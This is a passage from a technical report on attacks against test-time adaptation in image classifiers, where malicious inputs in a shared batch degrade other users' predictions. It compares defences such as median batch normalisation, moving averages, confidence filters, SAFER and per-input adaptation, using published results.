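The published average errors for sustained indiscriminate attacks on CIFAR-10-C, quoted earlier as 35.3% for TeBN and 35.7% for TENT, don't match the paper's own results for the 15 corruption types. Those results average 31.0% for TeBN and 31.4% for TENT. The TeBN average is the same as under a one-off attack, so the unexplained rise disappears. With MedBN, TENT's error rises only from 20.3% to 20.8%. Malicious inputs can also build up when a method uses a moving average, where error rises from 21.7% to 24.1% with ordinary statistics and from 17.8% to 20.6% with MedBN.

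Park and colleagues also varied the number of malicious inputs in one-off attacks on TeBN. These are the results for CIFAR-10-C with batches of 200:

| Malicious inputs | Targeted success, ordinary | Targeted success, MedBN | Indiscriminate error, ordinary | Indiscriminate error, MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.60% | 7.07% | 19.07% | 16.42% |
| 20 | 42.00% | 10.27% | 22.98% | 18.00% |
| 40 | 84.00% | 19.20% | 31.02% | 22.34% |
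| 60 | 96.67% | 26.80% | 40.14% | 28.00% |
| 80 | 99.47% | 38.27% | 50.52% | 34.24% |

An indiscriminate attacker needs roughly twice as many malicious inputs to do the same damage against MedBN as against ordinary statistics. A targeted attacker needs at least four times as many, since 80 malicious inputs succeed less often against MedBN than 20 do without it.

MedBN protects less well in small batches. With about 20% malicious inputs, the success rate of targeted attacks rose from 19% in batches of 200 to 29% in batches of 16 on CIFAR-10-C, and from 3% to 13% on CIFAR-100-C. With ordinary statistics, the rates in batches of 16 were far higher, between 84% and 91%.

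MedBN also protected other networks. On a 28-layer wide residual network, it lowered the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C from 86.67% to 24.53% and raised the error without an attack by 1.1 points. On a 29-layer ResNeXt network, it lowered the success rate on CIFAR-100-C from 96.67% to 3.07% and raised the error by 2.1 points.

In a segmentation test, a network trained on photographs of real streets labelled every pixel in computer-generated street scenes. One of the three images in each batch was malicious. Attacks on a chosen pixel succeeded 69.17% of the time with ordinary statistics and never with MedBN. Park and colleagues measured overall quality by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area, then averages the results over the classes. An indiscriminate attack lowered this score from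 25.43% to 17.11% with ordinary statistics, but only from 24.24% to 21.55% with MedBN.

### Whether the protection holds against other attacks

The attacker in these experiments knows that the network uses MedBN and optimises the malicious inputs accordingly. The median interferes with this optimisation, which makes the test less demanding than it sounds. The attacker works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the victim's prediction. The median of a channel equals a single activation, so a small change to any other activation doesn't move it. The attacker therefore learns very little about how to shift the median, even where a larger change would work. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute most of MedBN's protection to this effect, known as gradient masking. The masking is incomplete, however, because the spread still depends on every activation in the channel.

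Rifat and colleagues point out that the attacker can get around this problem by preparing the malicious inputs on a copy of the network with ordinary batch normalisation, where the optimisation works well, and then submitting them to the network with MedBN. They found MedBN "largely ineffective" on CIFAR-10-C against the same indiscriminate attack they had used to test adversarial training, again with 20% malicious inputs. They don't give error rates for this test in the text, so it isn't clear how much protection remained.

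Such inputs could still do harm through the spread, as the malicious activations of −9 do in the hypothetical channel.

Park and colleagues had tested an adaptive attack of their own, but their test doesn't address this objection. They added a term to the attacker's objective that penalises any difference between the medians of the malicious and benign activations. The table gives the targeted success rates against TENT on CIFAR-10-C. In the middle column, the attacker knows only the original network, as in a grey-box attack.

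| Batch statistics | White-box attack | Attacker knows only the original network | White-box attack with matching medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.36% | 53.73% | 31.87% |
| MedBN | 18.36% | 11.20% | 7.47% |

The extra term made the attack weaker against both kinds of statistics. This is unsurprising, because an attacker who matches the two medians puts half of the malicious activations on each side of the benign median, which leaves the overall median where it was. The test therefore does not show that MedBN withstands attacks designed to overcome it, only that this attack is poor. The grey-box result is more relevant, but the paper describes only a limit on what the attacker knows about the parameters, not a switch to ordinary batch normalisation when preparing the inputs.

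Nguyen and Nguyen tested their attack with and without MedBN, which replaces the batch mean with the median. The attack makes the network assign a chosen label to any picture that carries a particular visual pattern. Across five adaptation methods and two patterns on CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded in 79% to 96% of cases without MedBN and still in 72% to 84% with it.

But in these tests the attacker controlled half of the batch. The theorem applies only when less than half of the batch is malicious, and in the hypothetical channel the median already loses its advantage when the malicious share is 40%. The victim's picture also carries the attacker's pattern, whereas Park and colleagues left it unaltered in their tests. The result shows that MedBN offers little protection against an attacker who controls half of the batch, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who controls 10% or 20%.

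The evidence from Rifat and colleagues is therefore the more serious challenge, since their attacker stayed well within the minority condition. It also conflicts less with Park and colleagues' results than the wording suggests, because in their tests on CIFAR-10-C, MedBN prevented only about half of the extra errors from an indiscriminate attack. A better-prepared attack could plausibly reduce that further. Both challenges to MedBN use CIFAR-10-C, where it was already weakest. Its near-total protection on ImageNet-C has not been tested in the same way, which would require inputs prepared on ordinary batch normalisation and a malicious share of about 10%.

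MedBN also leaves the parameter updates open to attack. Su and colleagues' attacks on these updates worked better when the malicious inputs' features resembled those of benign inputs. Matching features weakened the attack in Park and colleagues' test, but that attack worked mainly through the batch statistics. Malicious inputs that resemble benign ones have little effect on a median but can still contribute misleading gradients to a method such as TENT.

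## Averaging statistics over successive batches

MedBN and mixing both treat each batch separately. An exponential moving average also draws on earlier batches, which dilutes the malicious inputs in the current batch with the benign inputs that came before. Each normalisation layer keeps running statistics for every channel and moves them part of the way towards each new batch $t$:

$$\hat{\mu}_t = \hat{\mu}_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\big(\mu_t - \hat{\mu}_{t-1}\big)$$

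Here $\mu_t$ is the mean of the new batch and $\hat{\mu}_t$ is the running mean. The running variance follows the same rule, and both start from the training-time statistics. The momentum $\alpha$ is the weight on the previous running statistics, so $\alpha = 0$ gives TeBN and $\alpha = 1$ gives the unadapted network. Park and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.8$. Some papers use the same letter or the word "momentum" for the weight on the new batch, so a value of 0.2 in those papers corresponds to $\alpha = 0.8$ here.

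### How a moving average differs from a fixed mix

Writing out the formula for the mean shows how much each batch contributes:

$$\hat{\mu}_t = \alpha^t\,\mu^{\text{train}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\alpha^{t-k}\mu_k$$

For the first batch, the moving average is the same as a fixed mix with a mixing weight of $\tau = \alpha$. After that, the fixed mix keeps the same share of training-time statistics however long the corruption lasts, while the moving average reduces that share with each batch. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the share falls to 33% after five batches, 11% after ten and 1% after twenty.

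A moving average removes the main drawback of a fixed mix, which leaves part of the natural shift uncorrected. Under a fixed mix, benign activations keep an offset of $\tau\delta + (1-\tau)A$, where $\delta$ is the natural shift and $A$ is the attacker's displacement. Once a moving average has settled on a steady corruption, the first term disappears and a single attacked batch causes an offset of only $(1-\alpha)A$. In the hypothetical channel, where $\delta = 1$ and $A = 2$, this offset is 0.4 with $\alpha = 0.8$, compared with 1.2 for a fixed mix with $\tau = 0.8$.

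### Protection and delay

In that channel, the mean is 1 for benign batches and −1 for attacked batches. Once the average has settled at 1, one attacked batch lowers it to $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$. If the next step keeps only positive values, it keeps 66% of the benign activations, compared with 98% under TeBN.

This protection weakens under repeated attacks. After $k$ consecutive attacked batches, the average is $-1 + 2 \times 0.8^k$, which is about −0.34 after five. From the fourth batch on, the offset is larger than in a network that never adapted. If the attack continues, the average approaches −1, its value under TeBN.

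The momentum also delays useful adaptation. If corruption begins while the average is still at the training-time mean of 0, one benign batch moves it 20% of the way to the corrupted mean, and five move it 67%. The table shows both effects for three values of $\alpha$.

| Momentum $\alpha$ | Mean after 1 attacked batch | Mean after 5 attacked batches | New shift absorbed after 1 benign batch | New shift absorbed after 5 benign batches | Batches needed to absorb 90% |
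|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.94 | 50% | 97% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.34 | 20% | 67% | 11 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 5% | 23% | 45 |

A moving average also carries the effect of an attack into later batches, whereas under TeBN the offset of 2 ends with the attacked batch. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the offset is 0.4 in the attacked batch, 0.32 in the next and 0.26 in the one after. These offsets eventually add up to 2, so the moving average spreads the same total displacement over more users. This probably reduces the total number of mistakes, because small shifts rarely change a label, but it also affects people who never shared a batch with the attacker.

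The variance takes longer to recover than the mean. The attacked batch raises the running variance from its proper value of 1 to 4.16. After five benign batches, the mean is back at 0.87, but the variance is still 2.04.

*MemBN* (Kang, 2024) keeps a queue of recent batch statistics in each normalisation layer. If such a queue held five batches with equal weights, one attacked batch would also move the mean to 0.6, but it would have no influence after leaving the queue. Five attacked batches in a row would move the mean to −1.

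### One-off and sustained attacks

Park and colleagues' results show how far these calculations apply to real networks. The table gives error rates for three ways of choosing the statistics, with 20% malicious inputs on CIFAR-10-C and 10% on ImageNet-C.

| Benchmark | Statistics | No attack | One-off indiscriminate attack | Sustained indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | TeBN | 14.92% | 31.02% | 31.01% |
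| | Fixed mix | 15.31% | 27.96% | 27.96% |
| | Moving average | 14.87% | 21.65% | 24.06% |
| ImageNet-C | TeBN | 66.62% | 81.46% | 81.47% |
| | Fixed mix | 66.62% | 77.28% | 77.24% |
| | Moving average | 68.35% | 73.21% | 75.21% |

For sustained attacks on CIFAR-10-C, the table again uses averages recalculated from the results for each corruption type. The paper prints 28.79% for the moving average.

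Sustaining the attack adds 2.4 points to the moving average's error on CIFAR-10-C and 2.0 points on ImageNet-C. It adds nothing to the error of TeBN or a fixed mix, which keep no statistics from earlier batches. The moving average still has the lowest error of the three under a sustained attack. It prevents about 43% of the errors that the attack adds to TeBN on CIFAR-10-C, and 54% on ImageNet-C.

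The single-channel calculation predicts a worse outcome, in which the protection eventually disappears. The results probably differ because the attacker prepares new malicious inputs to harm each batch's benign inputs, so successive batches push many channels in different directions and the displacements partly cancel. An attacker who accepted less immediate damage and pushed the same channels in the same direction every time might come closer to the calculated result. Park and colleagues did not test that strategy.

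Their CIFAR-100-C results for the sustained attack are hard to use because something other than the attack must have differed between the experiments. The moving average has a lower error under attack (38.24%) than without one (39.72%). TeBN's error is also almost 8 points lower under the sustained attack than under the one-off attack, although the two should match.

Sustaining a targeted attack on the moving average does not consistently raise its success rate. The rate falls from 18.18% to 16.13% on CIFAR-10-C and from 8.71% to 8.27% on CIFAR-100-C, but rises from 11.02% to 13.16% on ImageNet-C. This makes sense if each batch has a new victim and a new wrong label, because the lingering effects of earlier attacks then don't favour the current label. An attacker who wanted the same wrong label every time could benefit more from the accumulated effects.

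On CIFAR-10-C, adding the moving average to MedBN lowers the success rate of sustained targeted attacks from 19.20% to 8.13%. (The second figure appears one column too far to the left in the paper's summary table.) On ImageNet-C, adding the moving average raises MedBN's error under a sustained indiscriminate attack from 69.70% to 70.54%.

Without an attack, the moving average is about as accurate as TeBN on CIFAR-10-C but 1.7 points worse on ImageNet-C. This may be because the moving average takes time to adjust to each new corruption type, and each type lasts for only 25 batches in Park and colleagues' version of ImageNet-C, compared with 50 on CIFAR-10-C. If the moving average restarts for each type, the uncorrected part of the shift averages 16% over 25 batches and 8% over 50.

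### Streams in which successive pictures are similar

Moving averages can also raise accuracy when nobody is attacking, because an average over many batches covers more classes than a single batch. A motorway camera, for example, may record mostly vehicles for long stretches. If a batch contains mostly trucks, its mean includes features that trucks have in common, and subtracting it removes information that the network uses to recognise them. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) attributes the inaccurate statistics of small batches mainly to this lack of class variety.

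Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) built RoTTA for such streams in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*. It keeps a memory of 64 pictures, balanced across the predicted classes, and computes new statistics from them. The new statistics get a weight of 5%, so $\alpha = 0.95$. RoTTA also updates the scales and offsets. Its momentum is higher than Park and colleagues' 0.8, but its batches are smaller. The weight of old data halves after about 860 pictures in RoTTA and 620 in Park and colleagues' tests.

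Yuan and colleagues tested RoTTA on a stream that went through the CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 5, with pictures of the same class grouped together. The error rate was 43.5% without adaptation, 75.2% with TeBN and 25.2% with RoTTA. When they replaced RoTTA's moving average with batch statistics, its error rose to 75.4%. On CIFAR-100-C, the error rose from 35.0% to 51.3%. Removing RoTTA's memory also raised the error, to 47.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 46.3% on CIFAR-100-C, so the average isn't sufficient by itself. For this kind of stream, an operator has good reason to average the statistics even if attacks are unlikely.

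RoTTA also predicts labels for each batch before using it to update the statistics. Malicious inputs therefore can't change predictions in their own batch, which is how the Distribution Invading Attack works. They can still affect later batches if they enter the memory.

*SoTTA* (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested several methods against an indiscriminate version of that attack, which added one malicious picture, with only small pixel changes, for every benign one. The paper's own method, also called SoTTA, uses $\alpha = 0.8$ and takes its statistics from a memory of selected inputs. The table shows accuracy on benign pictures without and with the attack.

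| Benchmark | TeBN | RoTTA | SoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 78.4% → 55.9% | 75.5% → 78.4% | 82.2% → 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 53.7% → 29.2% | 48.7% → 51.5% | 60.5% → 61.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 27.1% → 17.4% | 29.7% → 32.0% | 39.8% → 41.1% |

Both averaging methods do better under attack, which is suspicious. The extra pictures double the length of the stream, which gives slow averages more time to settle, and slightly altered pictures may still carry useful information about the corruption. The attack also aims at benign inputs in the same batch, so it was poorly suited to RoTTA. Park and colleagues' attack on SoTTA did more harm with a smaller malicious share. With 20% malicious inputs on CIFAR-10-C, a one-off attack raised the error from 13.7% to 20.4%, and a sustained one raised it to 21.1%. Gong and colleagues' results therefore don't show that averaging makes a network immune to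 attack.

### Delay when the corruption changes

Most of these tests keep each corruption for thousands of images, which hides much of the error caused by a slow average. If the corruption in the hypothetical channel changed every five batches, an average with $\alpha = 0.8$ would leave a mean of 54% of each change uncorrected over those five batches.

Outdated statistics can even be worse than training-time statistics. Suppose the channel's running mean has settled at 1 when a new corruption moves the benign mean to −1. The running mean is then off by 1.6 in the first new batch, 1.28 in the second and 1.02 in the third. An unadapted network's mean would be off by 1 throughout.

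TeBN has no such delay. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested it on a stream of 256 batches that cycled through six CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 5. Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice, with 160 batches of other corruptions in between. TeBN's accuracy on either corruption differed by at most 0.1 points between its first and second appearances.

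In Gong and colleagues' results, the clearest sign that averaging can reduce accuracy comes from the corruption that lowers contrast. Without malicious inputs, RoTTA labelled 57.2% of these CIFAR-10-C images correctly, compared with 86.9% for TeBN. On the other 14 corruption types, RoTTA was at most 3.4 points behind. SoTTA, which uses a lower momentum, was 3 points behind TeBN on the contrast corruption and ahead on all the others.

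The way the formula averages variances may explain why contrast stands out. Suppose that reduced contrast lowers a channel's variance from 1 to 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the running variance has moved 90% of the way to the new value after 45 updates, but it is still about 0.11, eleven times too large. It takes about 90 updates to come within a factor of two of the new value. With batches of 64, each corruption type in Gong and colleagues' test lasted for only about 156 batches.

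Other evaluations don't show the same problem. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) tested a stream at severity 5 in which each corruption came from a different group than the one before. RoTTA's error on contrast was 15.3%, the same as TENT's. Over the whole CIFAR-10-C stream, error was 19.7% for RoTTA, 18.8% for TENT and 15.8% for CoTTA, which averages network weights over time but normalises with the current batch. RoTTA started far behind, with 19.0% error on the second corruption (defocus blur) against 11.8% for TENT, but it made fewer errors than TENT on the last five corruptions. Delay in the statistics should recur at every change, so it can't be the only reason for the slow start. The methods also update their parameters differently, so these results can't isolate the effect of averaging the statistics.

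A better test would vary $\alpha$ alone at several speeds of change. *RDumb++* (2026) used a suitable benchmark, with three transition speeds and a million images per stream. Park and colleagues describe the trade-off in choosing $\alpha$ but report results only for $\alpha = 0.8$.

One momentum value is unlikely to suit every stream. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that the best momentum on ImageNet-C varied with the type and severity of the corruption. That experiment averaged a network's weights instead of its normalisation statistics, so it is only indirect evidence. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* that the network receives no signal when conditions change, so an operator also can't simply restart the average at each change.

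Some methods therefore vary the momentum during use. The survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes a method that changes the momentum over time according to a decay factor, and *Unraveling Batch Normalization* proposes adapting it to include a wider variety of classes. Lowering $\alpha$ whenever the batch statistics jump would help the network catch up quickly with a new corruption, but it would also give an attacked batch more influence, because such a batch makes the statistics jump too. In the hypothetical channel, a rule that cut $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 0.2 after a jump would let a single attacked batch move the mean from 1 to −0.6 instead of 0.6.

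## Screening inputs and adapting to each input separately

A moving average dilutes malicious inputs but still includes them in the statistics. A filter excludes suspicious inputs from adaptation. Several adaptation methods already have one, although their designers intended it to exclude unhelpful inputs rather than malicious ones.

### Filters based on confidence

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, introduced EATA. (ETA, which appeared in the MedBN comparison, is EATA without a term that keeps important parameters near their original values.) Like TENT, it adjusts the scales and offsets by minimising entropy, but it gives each input $x$ a weight that depends on the entropy $H(x)$ of its prediction:

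$$S(x) = \begin{cases} e^{\,E_0 - H(x)} & \text{if } H(x) < E_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $E_0$ is $0.4 \ln C$ for $C$ classes. With ten classes this is 0.92, which corresponds to a probability of about 80% for the top class if the other nine share the rest equally. A second rule skips inputs whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones, mainly to save computing time.

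The filter came from an experiment on ImageNet-C pictures with Gaussian noise. Niu and colleagues sorted the pictures by entropy and adapted a network to only some of them. Low-entropy pictures helped the most, and adding those with very high entropy lowered accuracy, probably because uncertain predictions give unreliable gradients. The complete method, EATA, is also much more stable than TENT. On a mixture of all 15 corruption types at severity 5, accuracy was 18.0% without adaptation, 2.3% with TENT and 26.6% with EATA. SAR, a later method, uses the same kind of entropy threshold.

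SoTTA deals with streams that contain irrelevant inputs, such as pictures of objects outside the network's classes. Gong and colleagues noticed that networks are usually less confident about such inputs, so SoTTA adapts only to inputs whose top class has a probability above 99% on CIFAR-10-C, 66% on CIFAR-100-C or 33% on ImageNet-C. It also balances the predicted classes among the inputs it keeps.

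The table compares SoTTA's accuracy on benign CIFAR-10-C inputs with and without the confidence threshold, when one extra input is added for every benign one.

| Extra inputs | Without the threshold | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Pictures from CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 81.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 75.9% | 81.6% |
| Random noise | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| Malicious inputs | 84.3% | 84.5% |

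The threshold helps against every kind of irrelevant input. It makes almost no difference against malicious inputs, but this attack did no damage even without the threshold, so stronger attacks are a better test.

### Malicious inputs that pass the filter

Park and colleagues found that most malicious inputs on CIFAR-10-C had low entropy, in both targeted and indiscriminate attacks. They then applied the filters of ETA and SoTTA to batches in which 20% of the inputs were malicious. At least 15% of the inputs that passed were malicious. A malicious input was therefore at least about 0.7 times as likely to pass as a benign one, so the filters barely separated the two groups. Rifat and colleagues found a similar overlap with their own attack, where most malicious inputs also had low entropy.

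This is not surprising, because the attacker chooses malicious inputs for their effect on other people's predictions, which doesn't require the network to be uncertain about the malicious inputs themselves. An attacker who expected a filter could also add a term to the objective that rewards confident predictions.

EATA even gives the most confident inputs the largest weight, up to 2.5 times the weight at the threshold with ten classes and 16 times with 1,000. This may matter little in practice, because a prediction with almost no entropy has little left to minimise and so produces a small gradient. Both groups found many malicious inputs with small gradients. They conclude that SAR and SoTTA gain little protection from searching for stable parameter values, because that search is meant to limit the damage from large gradients.

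A more basic limitation of EATA's filter is that it controls only the parameter update. The network still computes its batch statistics from every input, including those the filter rejects. In Park and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, targeted attacks succeeded slightly more often against ETA than against TENT, which has no filter. When Gong and colleagues added one image of random noise, not designed as an attack, for every benign image, EATA's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 36.0%.

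SoTTA computes its statistics only from the inputs it selects, so its filter could in principle block the main attack. The evidence looks contradictory at first. When Rifat and colleagues ran the indiscriminate Distribution Invading Attack with almost invisible changes to 20% of each batch, it added about 14 percentage points to the error of each of TeBN, TENT, EATA, SAR and SoTTA. In Park and colleagues' tests, the attack added 16.1 points to TeBN's error but only 6.7 to SoTTA's.

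The likely explanation is SoTTA's moving average. Park and colleagues tested a moving average without a filter, and the attack raised its error by 6.8 points, almost the same as for SoTTA. Rifat and colleagues seem to have run SoTTA without averaging. When they later added training-time statistics as a defence, their result for a weight of zero was identical to their main result for SoTTA. If they did run it that way, both sets of experiments indicate that the filter itself gives almost no protection.

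### The cost of a stricter threshold

An operator could lower the entropy threshold to catch more malicious inputs, but the filter would reject heavily corrupted benign inputs first. With Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, 76% of benign images passed EATA's entropy filter at severity 3, but only 53% passed at severity 5. *REALM* (2023) reports that most ImageNet images with the heaviest Gaussian noise start above the threshold, which slows early adaptation. CIFAR-10 images with the same corruption naturally have low entropy, so many more pass.

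At its normal setting, the filter still lowered error at severity 5, from 71.6% to 65.7%. Niu and colleagues tried thresholds from $0.20 \ln C$ to $0.55 \ln C$ on this corruption and got the best results between $0.4 \ln C$ and $0.5 \ln C$. Lower thresholds left too few inputs for the network to learn from.

A stricter filter can also raise the malicious share of the inputs that pass. Suppose that all 40 malicious inputs in a batch of 200 have low enough entropy to pass. The malicious share is then about a quarter if 76% of the 160 benign inputs pass, and almost a third if only 53% do.

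*Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) criticises the fixed thresholds of ETA and SAR because they need careful design and may become unsuitable as the network changes. It proposes using the mean entropy of the current batch instead. This threshold adjusts to an unknown corruption, but an attacker can also move it. If the benign inputs have a mean entropy of 1.0 and a fifth of the batch is malicious with an entropy near zero, the threshold drops from 1.0 to about 0.8 and excludes benign inputs with entropies between those values.

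### SAFER: comparing altered copies of each input

A filter makes its decision from a single prediction for each input. Koziak and Guo developed SAFER, which checks several altered copies of the input against each other and can run on top of methods such as TENT. It works as follows:

1. SAFER makes four altered copies of each picture and keeps the original as a fifth version. Each copy undergoes up to three random changes, such as rotation or a change of contrast. At least one of them must be a blur or a filter that removes fine detail, because small adversarial changes consist largely of fine detail.
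2. The network computes a list of features for each version. SAFER standardises each feature across the batch and calculates how strongly the features of version $v$ correlate with those of every other version. The average of these correlations is the version's reliability $r_v$.
3. SAFER sets negative reliabilities to zero, discards the least reliable version $m$ and turns the rest into weights:

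$$w_v = \frac{\max(r_v, 0)}{\sum_{u \neq m} \max(r_u, 0)} \quad \text{for } v \neq m, \qquad w_m = 0$$

4. The final prediction is the weighted average of the remaining versions' predictions. TENT then minimises the entropy of this average instead of the entropy of the original's prediction.

Suppose the original has a reliability of 0.2 and the copies have 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. SAFER discards the original and gives the copies weights of 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%.

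SAFER computes the correlations across the whole batch, so every picture in it gets the same weights. If only some pictures are malicious, SAFER can't discard the originals of only those pictures. The shared weights also give pictures another way to affect each other's predictions.

Discarding or down-weighting a sharp original can lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. A variant called SAFER-A therefore gives the original a weight $\alpha$ that depends on how much it disagrees with the copies:

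$$\alpha = 0.65 - 0.40\,\sigma\big(3(s - 0.2)\big)$$

Here $s$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the original's features and the average features of the copies, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The original gets a weight of 51% if it agrees perfectly with the copies ($s=0$) and 28% if their features are unrelated ($s=1$). Its weight never falls below 25%.

### SAFER's results

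Koziak and Guo tested SAFER on PACS and Office-Home, which appeared earlier in this report, and on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. In all three, the test pictures differ from the training pictures in style or origin. The attackers don't know the deployed network, so they train a substitute on similar labelled data and use it to prepare adversarial examples in advance, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. These replace 0%, 50% or 100% of each batch. The table gives accuracy over all pictures, averaged over the four parts of each collection.

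| Collection | Method | 0% attacked | 50% attacked | 100% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | No adaptation | 80.1% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| | TENT | 85.3% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| | TENT with SAFER | 84.5% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| | TENT with SAFER-A | 85.8% | 75.0% | 63.8% |
| VLCS | No adaptation | 75.3% | 48.4% | 21.5% |
| | TENT | 72.2% | 47.1% | 25.1% |
| | TENT with SAFER | 69.4% | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| | TENT with SAFER-A | 71.5% | 59.9% | 49.6% |
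| Office-Home | No adaptation | 62.6% | 34.4% | 7.3% |
| | TENT | 63.2% | 35.0% | 9.5% |
| | TENT with SAFER | 59.5% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| | TENT with SAFER-A | 62.0% | 47.7% | 33.7% |

SAFER prevents most of the damage but lowers accuracy by 0.8 to 3.7 points when there is no attack. SAFER-A regains much of that accuracy but loses 12 to 18 points when every picture is malicious. Koziak and Guo's adversarially trained network, which doesn't adapt, loses almost no accuracy under the attack but is less accurate than TENT with SAFER at every attack rate.

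These figures include the attacked pictures themselves, so they mostly don't measure the risk to other users. If pictures had no influence on each other, accuracy at a 50% attack rate would lie about halfway between the other two columns, as it does for the unadapted network on PACS. TENT falls 3.5 points short of halfway on PACS and about 1.5 points short on VLCS and Office-Home. With SAFER, the shortfall is smaller on PACS and VLCS but slightly larger on Office-Home. This check is rough, because pictures also affect each other when all of them are malicious, but it suggests that SAFER mainly helps the network label altered pictures correctly.

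The attackers also did not design their pictures to change the predicted labels of other pictures in the batch, which is what the Distribution Invading Attack does. Blurring might weaken a version of that attack that relies on faint noise. It would probably do less against malicious inputs with unrestricted pixel values, because TENT would still compute batch statistics from the blurred inputs.

Much simpler measures work nearly as well as SAFER when half of the PACS pictures are attacked. TENT's accuracy was 80.1% when Koziak and Guo compressed every picture as a JPEG, 80.4% with an unweighted average of the five versions and 80.8% with the full method. The reliability weights matter more when every picture is malicious, and the three figures are then 75.8%, 76.8% and 79.8%. JPEG compression takes far less computation than SAFER, which sends five versions of each picture through the network.

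SAFER-A's accuracy under attack depends heavily on the two constants inside $\sigma$. On the art paintings in PACS, different values gave between 30% and 73% accuracy under a full attack, while accuracy without an attack stayed at about 84%. The best combination matched the ordinary version of SAFER under attack and beat it by about 4 points without one. But finding that combination required correct labels and a known attack, and an operator has neither.

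The protection also depends on the attacker not knowing about SAFER. On the art paintings, accuracy stayed at 73% when Koziak and Guo prepared the pictures with a stronger set of attacks on the substitute network. When the attacker instead optimised against SAFER's own random changes, accuracy fell to 13–18%, and to below 10% when the attacker averaged over four random versions at each step. SAFER-A and the unweighted average failed in the same way.

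### Adapting to each input alone

The surest way to stop malicious inputs from affecting other users is to adapt to each input separately and then restore the original network, so that attackers can spoil only the predictions for their own inputs. MEMO, the best-known method of this kind, makes many altered copies of an image, averages the network's predictions for them and adjusts the network to lower the entropy of that average. This favours confident predictions that agree across the copies.

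In their 2023 study, Wu and colleagues left out methods that adapt to each input separately. They noted that these methods avoid the risk from malicious test batches but usually perform worse than batched ones. Niu and colleagues' results on ImageNet-C at severity 5 support the claim about performance. The table gives the average error of a 50-layer network over the 15 corruption types.

| Method | Adapts to | Error |
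|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 82.0% |
| MEMO | One picture | 76.1% |
| Batch statistics | A batch | 66.5% |
| TENT | A batch, keeping updates | 57.4% |
| ETA | A batch, keeping updates | 51.9% |

MEMO achieves a little over a third of the improvement that batch statistics bring, and it needs 65 forward and 64 backward passes through the network for each image, compared with one forward pass for batch statistics. The mixing rule from 2020, applied to a single image, achieves about the same share of the improvement with much less computation.

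Whether isolation is worth this loss depends on the alternative. Under Park and colleagues' indiscriminate attack on the same benchmark and severity, TeBN had a higher error (81.5%) than MEMO, but MedBN had a lower one (69.7%). An operator who expects attacks of that strength would therefore get higher accuracy from MedBN than from full isolation, but less certain protection.

Batched methods aren't always much more accurate than MEMO, which adapts to each input separately. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, MEMO's error was 58.8%, slightly below the 59.7% of batch statistics but above ETA's 54.5%. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all severities, MEMO reached 19.6% on a network with group normalisation, while TENT reached 20.2% on one with batch normalisation. Because the networks differ, the CIFAR-10-C result doesn't show that MEMO is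 the better method, but it does show that a service can adapt to each input in isolation and still have competitive accuracy on an easier benchmark.

Some methods lose most of their benefit when they can't carry updates over from one input to the next. Test-Time Training, which learns from rotated pictures, lowered error on CIFAR-10-C from 22.8% to 15.6% when it kept its updates, but only to 21.5% when it restored the original network after every picture. TENT and ETA fail with a batch of one. Under heavy Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, both were 0.1% accurate, compared with 2.2% for the unadapted network. Niu and colleagues raised ETA's accuracy to 32.4% by adapting to a sliding window of 64 earlier pictures and the new one, but in a shared service those earlier pictures could come from an attacker.

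An operator could also form each batch from a single user's inputs and keep a separate copy of the adapted parameters for each user. This would confine an attack to the attacker's own account and give frequent users most of the benefit of batches, but it would not help someone who submits a single picture.

These comparisons date from 2022 and 2023 and involve convolutional networks, so they don't show how newer single-input methods compare. Results may also differ for vision-language models, which label a picture by matching it to written descriptions of the classes. Many of these models use layer normalisation, which, like group normalisation, computes its statistics within each input. Batched methods then can't gain from batch statistics, only from parameter updates that build up over many inputs, and these updates still let one user's inputs affect another's predictions.

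## Attackers without labels or access to other users' inputs

An operator who uses a defence gives up some accuracy on every batch but benefits only when someone attacks. How much accuracy is worth giving up therefore depends on what attackers can do in practice. Most of the tests so far assumed a well-informed attacker. The main form of the Distribution Invading Attack requires access to the current model and all other users' inputs, and the indiscriminate version also requires the correct labels. Later studies measured how much harm an attacker can do with less information.

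### The assumptions behind earlier attacks

Su and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker knows only the original network, because the adapted one changes constantly on the provider's servers. The attacker can't read other users' inputs. The attack must happen while other people are using the service, not before. The Distribution Invading Attack doesn't meet the first two conditions.

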